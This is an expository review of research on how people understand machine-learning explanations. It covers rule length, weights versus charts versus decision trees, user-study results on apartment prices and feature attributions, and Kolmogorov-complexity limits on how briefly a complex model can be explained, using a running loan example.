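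The difficulty ratings mostly followed the response times, which led the researchers to suggest that ratings might sometimes replace more expensive measurements. But they also cautioned that people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish faster, so the workers may have preferred quick questions for that reason alone.

The alien stories kept outside knowledge from distorting the results, but they also excluded any benefit a reader might get from knowing the subject. The tasks didn't require people to find a model's errors or decide whether to trust it, and Lage and colleagues leave how the results relate to such real tasks to future work. The figures for extra time per line and per concept are best read as estimates for careful people applying up to ten unfamiliar rules.

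### Removing details and grouping them

If extra material slows people down, cutting some of it should help. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) compared two ways of cutting material from a logic program's explanations. A logic program derives its answers from explicit rules and can list the rules it applied, but these lists often include details that don't affect the answer.

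In one example from Saribatur and colleagues, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it grows in water or mud. If every flower under consideration has spiky leaves, that condition doesn't help tell them apart, so an explanation can leave it out. They call this removal. Growing in water and growing in mud lead to the same conclusion, so an explanation can merge them into "water or mud", which they call clustering.

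Their definition of an irrelevant detail makes sure that the simplification is safe. Let P be the rules, F the facts about one case, AS the answers that the program derives, and m the simplification. The details are irrelevant for a chosen set of cases if, for every F in that set,

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F)).

Simplifying the program's answer must give the same result as simplifying the rules and facts and then deriving the answer. The definition applies only to the chosen cases, so the shorter rule could be wrong about a new flower with smooth leaves.

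In the experiment, people learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. They first saw examples with explanations, then judged six new cases for each kind of organism without explanations. Nineteen people got full explanations, 19 got clustered ones, 15 got explanations with details removed, and 44 got explanations with both simplifications. These groups total 97, although the paper gives a final sample of 99.

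People given clustered explanations were significantly more accurate than those given full ones (p = 0.009), and so were people given explanations with both clustering and removal (p = 0.016). Removal alone did not improve accuracy. People given both simplifications answered faster than those given full explanations (p = 0.018) or clustering alone (p = 0.017). Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and removal reduces effort.

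The evidence for removal is indirect, because all the significant differences in time involve the group that got both removal and clustering. Comparing that group with the one that got only clustering suggests that removal saves time once an explanation is clustered. Removal alone did not make people significantly faster than full explanations did, but with only 15 people in that group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The overall test for accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.049), so the benefit of clustering also needs confirmation in a larger group.

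Saribatur and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why removing details did not improve accuracy. The full explanations may already have been simple enough, or participants may not have realised why some details were missing. Neither simplification significantly changed people's confidence, and the groups found their explanations equally useful.

Clustering may have helped because the explanations contained more information about the rule, not because they were simpler. The full explanation for a flower in a pond mentions only water, while the clustered explanation mentions "water or mud", which also prepares the participant for a flower in mud. Participants read "water or mud" rather than a new name for the cluster, such as "wet", so the success of clustering doesn't conflict with the trouble that named concepts caused in the alien experiments.

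### When more detail helps

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) give a more direct example of people benefiting from longer explanations in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* They built a music recommender and explained its choices to 17 people without a background in computer science. The recommender first searched about 200,000 listeners for people whose tastes were similar to the participant's, which gave it a list of artists. It then used 100 decision trees to predict which of those artists' songs the participant would like.

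The researchers varied the explanations' soundness, meaning how truthful each part is, and their completeness, meaning how much of the system they cover. The soundest version described a sample of the actual decision trees, while the least sound replaced them with a single feature, such as loudness. The most complete version showed all 15 similar listeners, a measure of the system's certainty and a diagram of the whole process. The least complete showed five listeners and left out the certainty measure and the diagram.

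Four groups each got a different explanation. One was high in both properties, one was medium in both, and the other two were each high in one and low in the other. The researchers expected the medium explanation to be the best compromise and the one high in both to overload people. They scored each participant's understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements about the system from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a 0-to-10 scale. People who got the explanation high in both properties had three of the four highest scores, and most people in the medium group scored near the bottom.

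Completeness seemed to be more useful than soundness. People in the two groups with highly complete explanations mentioned an average of 5.5 features that the recommender used, compared with 4.3 in the other groups. They also mentioned fewer features that it didn't use, 4.6 compared with 6.3. People whose explanations were highly sound but incomplete studied the complicated decision trees, and their scores were among the lowest. People in the two groups with highly sound explanations looked at an overview of the system about half as often as those with the least sound version.

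Simplifying the reasons too far also had a drawback. People who got complete but less sound explanations thought reading them was well worth the effort, but they gave the three lowest ratings for trust. One participant couldn't understand why loudness was repeatedly the only reason given.

Each group had only four or five people, so these results are observations rather than reliable estimates. Kulesza and colleagues describe the work as a qualitative study. The questions were about music participants had just heard, and sessions lasted up to two hours. Few people would spend that long on an explanation of a recommendation or a loan decision.

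Larger models can also seem easier to understand. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* describes a 2011 survey in which Allahyari and Lavesson asked people to judge classification models. People found larger models more comprehensible than smaller ones for a dataset about labour agreements, but they preferred the smaller models for a dataset about contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson thought people knew too little about contact lenses to follow a complex model, while the extra steps and attributes in the labour models may have helped them understand the decision.

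The same paper mentions a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision-tree algorithm's rules as too short. A doctor who expects a diagnosis to depend on five signs may reasonably distrust a rule that uses two. But such judgments don't show that anyone could apply longer rules faster or more accurately.

### Larger models and fuller explanations

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers lengthened different things. In the alien experiments, a longer decision set described a larger model. A two-line set fully explained a two-line model, so further lines could only add work. Kulesza and colleagues kept the recommender the same and changed how much of it they explained. A shorter explanation left participants to guess at the rest, and some of their guesses were wrong. Both results can be right, because a smaller model is easier to apply and a fuller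 explanation of a given model can be easier to learn from.

The questions also differed. To answer a question about one alien, a participant needed only a few conditions. Kulesza and colleagues asked why the system had chosen each song and scored people on their understanding of the whole process, so explanations that covered more of it had an advantage. Similarly, the refused borrower needs the reason for a single decision, while the regulator needs to see much more of the model.

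Prior knowledge probably explains part of the rest. Someone who knows about labour agreements can connect an additional attribute to what they already know, and a missing one may bother them. The alien experiments were designed to remove that advantage. More detail isn't always safer, even for knowledgeable readers. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues in which very detailed explanations from clinical decision systems increased trust but also made people rely on the systems too much.

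Counting lines can't capture these differences. In *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems*, Sabbatini proposes a formula that also considers how many conditions a rule combines, how many alternatives it allows and whether the order of the rules matters. Including order is useful because a reader can consider each rule in a decision set separately, but in an ordered list the eighth rule applies only if the first seven do not. The same line therefore takes more effort to interpret near the end of the list than at the start. The formula also has settings for how well a particular user tolerates each kind of complexity.

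Sabbatini's formula leaves out the output side of rules, which is reasonable when the output is a simple label such as "approve" or "refuse". With longer outputs, it would miss a source of delay, since additional output terms also tended to slow people down in the alien experiments. The settings of any such formula also mean little without measurements from real readers.

A better test would keep one model fixed and vary both how much of it people see and the names it uses. It would include people who know the subject and people who don't, and ask them about single outputs as well as the model as a whole. In the loan example, the test could give the term "overstretched" to applicants who see it once and to loan officers who use it for a month. The alien experiments suggest that the term would slow the applicants down. It is unclear whether a month is enough for it to save the officers time.

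## Weights, charts and rules compared

The alien experiments varied the length and wording of a decision set but always presented it as rules. A designer can often present the same model as weights, charts or rules. With weights, the reader has to multiply and add. With charts, the reader still adds but reads heights off a line instead of multiplying, and branching rules require only comparisons.

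### One applicant in three forms

The refused applicant from the loan example earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and has missed one payment, so a reader with the weights calculates 8 − 6 − 4 = −2.

In this model, each of the three features has a chart with a straight line whose height gives the points. The reader finds $40,000 on the income chart and reads off 8, reads −6 and −4 off the other two charts, and adds the three numbers. Charts can also show patterns that a single weight can't: if the bank stopped adding points for income above $60,000, the income line would level off there.

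If applicants owe nothing, $10,000 or $20,000 and have missed at most one payment, the rules can be a decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions that gives the same decisions as the points. This applicant answers three of the questions. The bank refuses them because they have missed a payment, owe $20,000 and earn less than $50,000.

The table shows the number of steps. The times are based on one second for each reading and two for each calculation, the values Rawshan and colleagues use in their model of how people use explanations. The times don't include comparisons.

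| Form | Readings | Calculations | Comparisons | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 values, 3 weights | 3 multiplications, 2 additions | 1 | 16 seconds |
| Charts | 3 values, 3 heights | 2 additions | 1 | 10 seconds |
| Rules | 3 values, 3 questions | None | 3 | 6 seconds |

The tree is the quickest to follow but the hardest to remember. It has five income cut-offs ($15,000, $20,000, $30,000, $35,000 and $50,000), and each applies to only one combination of debt and missed payments. The formula has three weights. If debts could take ten values instead of three, the tree would need 19 cut-offs, while the formula would stay the same.

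The forms also differ in how easily they show what the applicant could change. The tree shows the $50,000 salary directly, while a reader with the weights has to calculate it. But the reader can also calculate the $6,700 debt repayment from the weights, which this tree can't show because it only covers debts in steps of $10,000.

### Apartment prices with visible and hidden workings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea that people who can follow a model's arithmetic are better at noticing its mistakes. In four online experiments, about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The simpler version of the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000.

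The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. One group saw this two-feature formula, and another saw an eight-feature formula that also included features such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Two groups each saw the predictions of one of these models but not its formula, and the last group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed, and the two models' rounded predictions agreed on every apartment but one.

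After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve more. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which neither model handles well. One of them, which was invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The simple formula gives a price of 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too much for such a small apartment.

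The researchers pre-registered three hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected people to predict the output of the visible two-feature model most accurately, and to follow that model more closely on ordinary apartments than the hidden eight-feature model. They also expected the groups to differ in how well they corrected the model's mistakes, but didn't predict which group would do best. Understanding a model could help people correct it or make them more willing to follow it.

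The first hypothesis was right. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions much better than the other groups did. The test statistic implies a large gap of almost 0.9 standard deviations. The visible eight-feature model was the hardest to predict, even harder than the hidden models. The researchers found this in an analysis they hadn't planned, but it happened again in the second experiment.

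The second hypothesis failed. On ordinary apartments, people's estimates were about as close to the hidden eight-feature model's predictions as to the visible two-feature model's (p = 0.5). The researchers chose the sample size to give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they probably didn't miss a large effect. People with any of the models made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions.

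On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's workings corrected it less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The paper's statistics imply that their estimates were about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation, closer to the model's inflated price. The other unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms, showed no such difference. The second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, found the same pattern, with a gap of about a third of a standard deviation on the three-bathroom apartment.

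In the third experiment, 999 people estimated all the prices before seeing the model. This time, showing the model's workings did no harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had kept people from noticing the odd combination of rooms, and that estimating the price first gave them a chance to notice it. Another possible reason is anchoring, where a number people have just seen or written pulls their next answer towards it. In the first two experiments, people who understood the formula had just written down a price that was too high.

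The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction. Half the participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the model's workings again led people to correct it less, by about a third of a standard deviation (p < 0.001). With the warning, the difference was not significant for either of two three-bathroom apartments (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101).

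The harm is well established for this task, since it appeared in three of the four experiments, but overload is only one possible cause. Seeing that every bathroom adds $350,000 also gives people a reason to believe the high price, and a warning would weaken that reason too. The formula is still useful for finding mistakes in advance. The researchers saw from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and used this to design the three-bathroom apartment. Someone checking a model before a bank adopts it could find mistakes the same way, but a loan officer handling one application after another is in a position more like the participants'.

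### Counting the load of a chart

The apartment experiments showed the model's workings only as weights. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) compared weights with curves and tried to calculate in advance how much mental effort a set of charts demands. Their curves come from a generalized additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the heights. Such a model can be more accurate than a weighted sum, but a reader may have to study twelve charts if it has twelve features.

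They count "visual chunks" by dividing a curve wherever it changes from rising to falling or back, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. They treat a straight-line chart as a unit of its own. They also use lollipop charts, where the position of a dot on a bar shows a feature's weight, and count each bar as another kind of unit. The cognitive load is then proportional to

C + αL + βB,

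where C is the number of chunks in all the curves, L is the number of straight-line charts and B is the number of bars. The constants α and β convert lines and bars into the equivalent number of curve chunks.

The researchers estimated the constants by timing 305 people as each memorised one of 27 sets of charts. The sets covered 4, 8 or 12 features, with different shares of curves, lines and bars. Each straight-line chart added 0.071 to the logarithm of the time, each bar added 0.048 and each curve chunk added 0.039. If these are natural logarithms, the increases in time are about 7%, 5% and 4%.

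These figures give α = 0.071/0.039, or about 1.8, which matches the paper. They give a β of about 1.2, but the paper's value is 0.686, which is roughly the ratio of a bar to a straight line. Bars are quicker than straight lines with either value of β, but the value used affects how bars compare with curves.

The calibration supports counting charts more than counting the turns in their curves. For a fixed number of charts, extra turns went with slightly shorter study times. The figure for a curve chunk is positive only because Abdul and colleagues combined this effect with the much larger increase in time from adding a whole chart. Their curves averaged about 3.4 chunks each, and the number of chunks rose almost in step with the number of charts.

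The next step was to build models with less load. Training chooses the curves f₁, f₂ and so on that minimise

Σⱼ (yⱼ − Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ ∫ fᵢ″(t)² dt.

In this formula, yⱼ is the true price of house j and xᵢⱼ is its value for feature i. The first part measures the errors and the second measures how sharply the curves bend. A larger λ penalizes bending more, which makes the curves smoother, and a straight line has no penalty.

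The formula doesn't include load. A separate search drops the features that predict the outcome least well and replaces nearly straight curves with straight lines. It trains a new model for each combination, and the researchers then calculate each model's load and choose one. On two of the four datasets, some of these mixed models were about as accurate as the full set of curves and had about as little load as the bars.

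The main study used house prices in Boston and had 398 participants, although the reported sizes of the three groups add up to 381. One group got only bars, one got only curves and one got a mixture. Participants memorised the charts and drew some of them from memory. Then they saw the charts again and answered questions such as how much the price would change if a feature rose by a given amount.

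People studied the bars and the mixture for less time than the curves (p = 0.0043) and remembered them more accurately (p < 0.0001). But when they could see the charts again, people with the curves answered questions about changes in price most accurately, and people with only bars least accurately (p < 0.0001). Several participants found the bars hard to use because they had to do the multiplication themselves. With a curve, they could read two heights and subtract.

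So the form that people remembered best was also the one that made it hardest to work out the effect of a change. The paper contradicts itself on which form people found easier. In its statistical test, the bars and the mixture came out ahead of the curves, but according to its summary, the bars were the least easy to understand. Participants had to pass a chart-reading test, and only 21% of those who attempted the survey took part, so most of the public would probably struggle more with all three forms.

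### Seven ways to use rules and weights

Rawshan and colleagues compared weights with decision trees. They first asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs and while changing one feature to alter an output. From the recordings, they identified seven strategies the students used.

When using weights for forward simulation, some students multiplied and added roughly, often skipping features with small effects. Others ignored the exact weights and relied on an impression of how strongly, and in which direction, each feature affected the output. The researchers call this second strategy feature attribution, although the scores are the students' own mental estimates, not the output of an explanation method. With a tree, students followed the branches from the top.

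Students used four strategies for counterfactual simulation. Those with weights either calculated the required change or adjusted an influential feature until the total felt right. Those with a tree moved a feature past a cut-off. Students with either form sometimes just repeated an earlier change.

The researchers then built CoXAM, a computer model of a reader who chooses among these strategies. It gives each strategy s a value

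V(s) = U(s) − γT(s),

where U is the chance of a right answer, T is the expected time in seconds and γ is the cost of a second to that reader. For example, CoXAM's impression strategy gets 75.5% of the wine questions right in 11.2 seconds, while following a tree gets 72.1% right in 8.7 seconds. The tree is the better choice for anyone who would give up more than about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy to save a second.

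The main experiment had 340 participants and used two datasets, wine quality and mushroom edibility. A neural network sorted the wines and mushrooms into "Type 1" and "Type 2" using six features, and participants got weights, a tree or a mixture of the two as an approximate explanation. The explanation was on screen for half of the questions. The paper reports 27,600 trials, but 340 people with 80 trials each make 27,200.

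The table shows how accurate the simulated readers were with each strategy when they could see the explanation. Rawshan and colleagues fitted them to the participants' answers, so the figures are estimates of how well each strategy works rather than direct measurements.

| Strategy | Task | Mushrooms | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: rough calculation | Forward | 64.6% | 48.6% |
| Weights: impression of each feature | Forward | 49.4% | 75.5% |
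| Rules: following the branches | Forward | 74.6% | 72.1% |
| Weights: calculating the change | Counterfactual | 48.9% | 47.3% |
| Weights: adjusting by impression | Counterfactual | 44.9% | 50.3% |
| Rules: crossing a cut-off | Counterfactual | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| Either: repeating an earlier change | Counterfactual | 32.7% | 20.9% |

CoXAM's overall accuracy in forward simulation was typically within about 2 percentage points of the participants'. In counterfactual simulation, the gap was about 5.5 points. This is good agreement, but the researchers inferred people's strategies from their answers, and the times rely partly on the assumption that each reading takes one second and each calculation two. When both forms were available, CoXAM mostly used the tree because it was quicker. People might choose differently if those assumptions are wrong.

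### Reading an explanation and remembering it

Participants' results differed most when the explanation was removed. With a tree in view, people correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs and 74.8% of the wine outputs. Without it, they predicted 63.9% correctly on both datasets. People given weights did about equally well with and without them.

CoXAM offers a plausible reason. It stores each weight as one memory, linked to the name of its feature. But for each question in a tree, it has to recall the feature, the cut-off and where the branch leads, and one mistake can send it down the wrong path. A feature can also appear twice with different cut-offs. One student in the think-aloud study remembered a cut-off of 0.72 as 0.56.

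A pilot for the apartment experiments also suggests that a few weights are easy to learn. Before seeing the model's predictions, participants who had seen the two-feature formula gave estimates close to them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think these participants had learned the values of a bathroom and a square foot from earlier apartments.

The better form also depended on the data. On mushrooms, with the explanation in view, people with rules got 78.7% right and people with weights got 65.6%. On wine, with the explanation hidden, people with weights got 72.3% right and people with rules got 63.9%. Rawshan and colleagues point out that the relationships in the mushroom data are less linear, which suits a tree, and that the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. With only two datasets, it is hard to tell which difference mattered more.

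The size of the explanation made no significant difference in this experiment. Some people got three weights and others six, and the trees were two or three questions deep. These ranges are small, so the result doesn't conflict with the trouble people had with eight visible weights in the apartment experiments.

Counterfactual simulation was harder than forward simulation for both rules and weights. On the wine data, 26.8% of the changes people made with rules altered the output, compared with 43.6% for weights. The forms did not differ significantly on the mushroom data.

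The explanation itself also caused some of the failures. When CoXAM's simulated readers moved a wine past a cut-off, they changed the tree's output 61.3% of the time but the neural network's output only 33.2% of the time. The tree's output matched the network's on 90% of the original wines, but evidently on far fewer of the altered ones. A small error in the explanation matters most when a change only just crosses a cut-off. An applicant who followed such a tree could raise their income to the stated cut-off and still be refused.

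### Feature attributions on and off the screen

The weights and trees in that experiment were global explanations. A companion study, *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), tested local explanations on 335 people. One group saw feature attributions from LIME or SHAP, drawn as red or blue bars to show which output each feature favoured. Another saw importance scores, which keep only the features that support the output and set the others to zero. A third group got no explanation. After ten training examples, participants predicted outputs for new cases with and without the explanation in view.

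| Explanation | Forest type | Income | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, in view | 94.7% | 85.8% | 83.8% |
| Attributions, hidden | 56.6% | 79.7% | 66.7% |
| Importance scores, in view | 61.7% | 80.1% | 65.4% |
| Importance scores, hidden | 58.6% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| No explanation at any point | 58.0% | 68.4% | 61.3% |

The high scores people achieved with attributions in view are weak evidence of understanding, because the attributions describe the output that people had to predict. Someone who sees more blue than red can answer without knowing anything about forests or the model. Hase and Bansal designed their forward test to avoid this problem. When people could no longer see the bars, they did no better on forest types than those who had never had an explanation.

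Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people who trained with explanations did significantly better afterwards than people who trained without them, but their statistical tables support this for only one of the six comparisons. In that comparison, people who trained with importance scores on wine scored 69.1%, against 61.3% for those who trained without explanations. People who trained with attributions also scored higher on income and wine, but those differences could be due to chance.

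The form of the explanation affected how people reasoned. In a preliminary study with 20 students, everyone given attributions learned to add up the bars. Those given importance scores used several strategies, and some looked for patterns in the scores while ignoring the features' values. This can easily go wrong because a high value and a low value can have the same score. Removing the negative scores simplifies the chart but also removes the information from which people learned how to use it.

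### Whether one form is best

Earlier comparisons of rules and weights have had mixed results. Rawshan and colleagues cite two studies, by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2018 and Slack and colleagues in 2019. In the first, rules helped people predict outputs more precisely and with less effort. In the second, which was larger, decision trees were easier to work through than weights. Hase and Bansal found that LIME's weights helped more than rules in forward simulation, but that neither was clearly better in counterfactual simulation. In a 2022 study by Arora and colleagues, weights helped people edit text to change a model's output.

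The newer experiments suggest why. Rules did well when people could look at them and the data suited a tree, and badly when people had to remember them. The same person could therefore do better with rules when the page is in front of them and better with weights when it isn't. The result of a comparison that tests only one of these conditions wouldn't apply to the other.

The choice of form should depend on what the reader has to do. A short tree is probably best for a loan officer who can look at the explanation while working, if the tree matches the model closely. Someone who has to judge applications from memory would do better with a few weights. Curves are a good choice for an applicant who wants to know how much a higher income would help, as long as they can read charts.

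This advice is tentative because none of these experiments compared weights, curves and trees on the same model, and most participants were members of the public working with a few features. The apartment results also suggest that a loan officer who understands the form perfectly may still need a separate warning when an application is unusual.

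## Why a short explanation of a complex model leaves something out

In Rawshan and colleagues' experiment, people sometimes failed because the decision tree didn't match the neural network it was supposed to explain. A bigger tree might have matched the network better, but it would probably have been harder to use. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that no form of explanation can avoid this trade-off, because an explanation much simpler than the model must get something wrong. The central theorem is correct and takes only a few lines to prove, but it applies only to explanations that imitate the whole model, with simplicity measured by the length of a computer program.

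### An explanation as a simpler function

Rao treats a model as a function f that gives an output for every possible input, and an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates f. In the loan example, f is the points formula. The function g could be a rule to refuse anyone who owes more than $10,000 and has missed a payment, and to accept everyone else.

The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes g. A list of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can print it. No general procedure can calculate K(g), but the length of any program that computes g is an upper limit on it.

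Rao then defines two quantities. The least error possible at complexity k is

ε(k) = min { error(f, g) : K(g) ≤ k },

and the least complexity possible at error δ is

κ(δ) = min { k : some g with K(g) ≤ k has error(f, g) ≤ δ }.

Suppose the best single rule for explaining a bank's model gets the model's decision wrong for 10 applicants in 100, the best three rules get 4 wrong, and the best ten get none wrong. If we count rules instead of bits, ε(1), the lowest error a reader can get from one rule, is 10%, and κ(5%), the fewest rules a reader needs for an error of at most 5%, is 3.

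Designers can choose between such options by minimising a sum. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the goal in roughly this form:

mismatch(g) + λ · size(g).

Size can be the number of rules or the depth of a tree. A larger λ leads to a shorter explanation. The right value of λ depends on the reader and the task, and the formula doesn't determine it.

### The complexity gap

Rao's main theorem is that if g is simpler than f, the two functions give different outputs for at least one input. The proof is by contradiction:

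1. Suppose g is simpler than f but gives the same output for every input.
2. The shortest program for g then also computes f.
3. So f has a program of length K(g), which means that K(f) is no larger than K(g).
4. This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

Rao requires g to be simpler by more than a constant, but the proof works without the constant if both functions are measured in the same programming language.

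K(f) depends on what the model computes, not on its size. A neural network with a million weights might compute the bank's three-weight formula, which would then be a short and perfect explanation of the network. The theorem also covers every possible input, including ones nobody will ever enter, and it doesn't indicate how many of the explanation's outputs will differ from the model's. Suppose a bank's model follows the points formula except that it always accepts one customer, identified by a random 40-digit reference number. Describing this exception takes about 130 bits, so an explanation that omits it can be much simpler than the model and still be right about everybody else.

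The size of the error therefore depends on how one measures it. The worst-case error is the largest difference on any input, so with yes-or-no outputs a single mistake makes it as large as possible. The average error weights each input by how often it occurs, so one privileged customer hardly affects it.

An explanation simpler than the model can even have an average error of zero. If a model gives erratic scores to applicants aged over 150, an explanation can leave these scores out without being wrong about any real applicant. This contradicts Rao's claim that every explanation simpler than the model has an average error above zero. The omission is harmless only until somebody types 200 into the age field, by accident or to exploit the model, and gets a score that the explanation doesn't predict.

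A small average error can also hide a serious omission. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how well simple linear stand-ins matched neural networks that predict numbers. Some matched closely but lost the extra accuracy that the network had over simpler models. In several cases, the stand-ins predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data. If a bank uses a network because it handles a few unusual applicants better, an explanation of that network could be right about almost everyone except those applicants.

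### Counting functions and descriptions

A counting argument shows that most functions have no short description. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. A yes-or-no function assigns an answer to each combination, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such functions. Adding up the possible descriptions of each length from 0 to 20 bits gives 2²¹ − 1, or about 2.1 million. Each description can specify at most one function exactly, so at most about one function in 2,048 has an exact description of 20 bits or fewer, whatever language the descriptions use.

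Allowing a few mistakes lets each description cover many more functions. A description that may be wrong for one of the 32 combinations can cover 33 functions, the one it specifies and the 32 that differ from it for a single combination. The table gives the largest share of functions that the 20-bit descriptions could cover.

| Mistakes allowed | Functions per description | Largest possible share covered |
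|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 1 | 0.05% |
| 1 of 32 | 33 | 1.6% |
| 2 of 32 | 529 | 26% |
| 3 of 32 | 5,489 | No limit from counting |

At three mistakes, or about 91% fidelity, the argument no longer rules anything out. But 20 bits is a lot here, because a full list of the answers takes only 32. With ten features, the full list takes 1,024 bits. Rao proves that for almost all functions, any explanation much shorter than the full list is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. The theorem is stated for explanations nearly as long as the list, but the proof works only up to about 18% of the list's length. For ten features, that is roughly 170 bits, or about 20 characters of ordinary text.

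When there are more models than short explanations, some different models must share an explanation. For instance, two banks could give their customers the same rule about debt and missed payments, although only one of them lends to the applicant who earns $90,000. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) similarly notes that the simpler models that explanation methods substitute for the original can differ from it by any amount.

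Almost all the functions in this count are random, unlike trained models. A random function can't be learned from examples, because its outputs on known cases don't help predict its outputs on other cases. The argument therefore shows that no method can explain every possible model briefly and exactly, but not how complex a particular bank's model is.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to close this gap by starting from the task. If the right answers are complex and the model gives them reliably, the model must contain some of that complexity. Their inequality also covers models that choose their outputs partly at random, as language models do. Ignoring small terms, it is

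S + E ≥ C,

where S is the model's average surprise at the right answer, E is the length of a completely faithful explanation, and C is the average Kolmogorov complexity of the right answer given the question. If C is 1,000 bits and S is 200, the explanation needs at least 800 bits.

This result is more relevant than one about random functions, but the limit it sets can be low. An answer is never much more complex than its own length, because a program can contain the answer itself. For a chatbot that writes one-page answers, the inequality can't prove that an explanation must be longer than about a page, though a complete one would surely be far longer.

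### More features and smaller neighbourhoods

The number of features affects how long an explanation may have to be. Rao considers L-Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. One can approximate such a function of d features by scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, cutting each range into m equal intervals and recording the output at the centre of each of the mᵈ resulting cells. Every point is within √d/(2m) of the centre of its cell, so the error is at most L√d/(2m).

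Ten intervals per feature give 1,000 cells for three features, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. Halving the error limit doubles the number of intervals per feature, which multiplies the number of cells by 8 for three features and by 4,096 for twelve.

A grid is only one way to describe a function, though, and often an inefficient one. A points formula with twelve features needs only twelve weights, while the grid needs a trillion cells. Rao also claims that a matching lower limit applies to every Lipschitz function, which can't be right, because a function that always gives the same output needs only one number. The growth is unavoidable for the most irregular functions. If the output can rise or dip slightly in each cell independently of the others, there are 2 to the power mᵈ possible patterns, and by the counting argument most of them need about mᵈ bits.

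Real data can make the task easier because features tend to vary together. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 features lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, so the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000. This result concerns average error, so it ignores combinations that don't occur in the data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments included an unusual combination of this kind, an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and that was where people most needed to notice the model's mistake.

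A local explanation avoids most of the growth because it has to match the model only near one input. Within a distance r of that input, the output changes by at most Lr. If this is within the permitted error, a single number is enough. The refused borrower's score is −2. For anyone with the same debt and missed payments and an income within $1,000 of the borrower's, the score differs by at most 0.2. "The score is about −2" is therefore an accurate explanation for all of them, but it gives no information about someone who earns $90,000. Rao claims that local explanations stay almost as short in larger neighbourhoods, but the proof leaves out the space needed to store different values for different parts of the neighbourhood.

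Practical methods such as LIME use a weighted sum, which can cover a wider area than a single number. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) warns that a method can match the model well on average over a neighbourhood and still be wrong about the cases that share the features named in the explanation, which are the cases a reader would naturally apply it to. In the paper's experiments, LIME matched the model better on average than methods that must agree with the model exactly on the case being explained, but it lost this advantage on the cases that share the named features. But when explanations were short enough to be practical, a small average error was a reliable sign that they were right about those cases too.

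A local explanation may also reveal less about the model than it appears to. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start with all the functions the model could be. They keep those that give the right output for one person, and then only those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels. An explanation can rule out many functions without being informative in this sense.

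Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would alter the output, are provably uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, roughly any smooth one. SHAP scores are provably uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative under stronger assumptions about the model, such as a limit on how fast its output can change or on the depth of the tree.

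For example, the refused borrower might learn that an income of $60,000 would raise the score to 2. With only that information, an income of $61,000 could still lead to a refusal. If the bank also guarantees that a change of up to $10,000 in income never changes the score by more than 2 points, the borrower knows that, with the same debt and missed payments, any income from $50,000 to $70,000 would be enough.

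### Program length and human readers

Rao equates Kolmogorov complexity with the least mental effort needed to understand a function. He offers no experiment to support this, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

The length of an explanation depends on the vocabulary available. Consider a model with ten yes-or-no features that outputs yes when an odd number of them are true, a property called parity. A decision tree for this model has to test all ten features on every path, because changing any one of them changes the output. The tree therefore needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endpoints, and no weighted sum of the features with a cut-off can represent the model. But one sentence describes it completely, and a tree that could test whether the number of true features is odd would need only two endpoints.

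Feldman's experiments included a small example of this problem. The hardest of his six equal-sized types of concept was parity, which depends on whether an odd number of three features is present. Its shortest formula contains ten mentions of features because the formulas have no symbol for "odd". Someone who already knows the rule only has to count the features that are present, but Feldman's participants had to find the pattern themselves.

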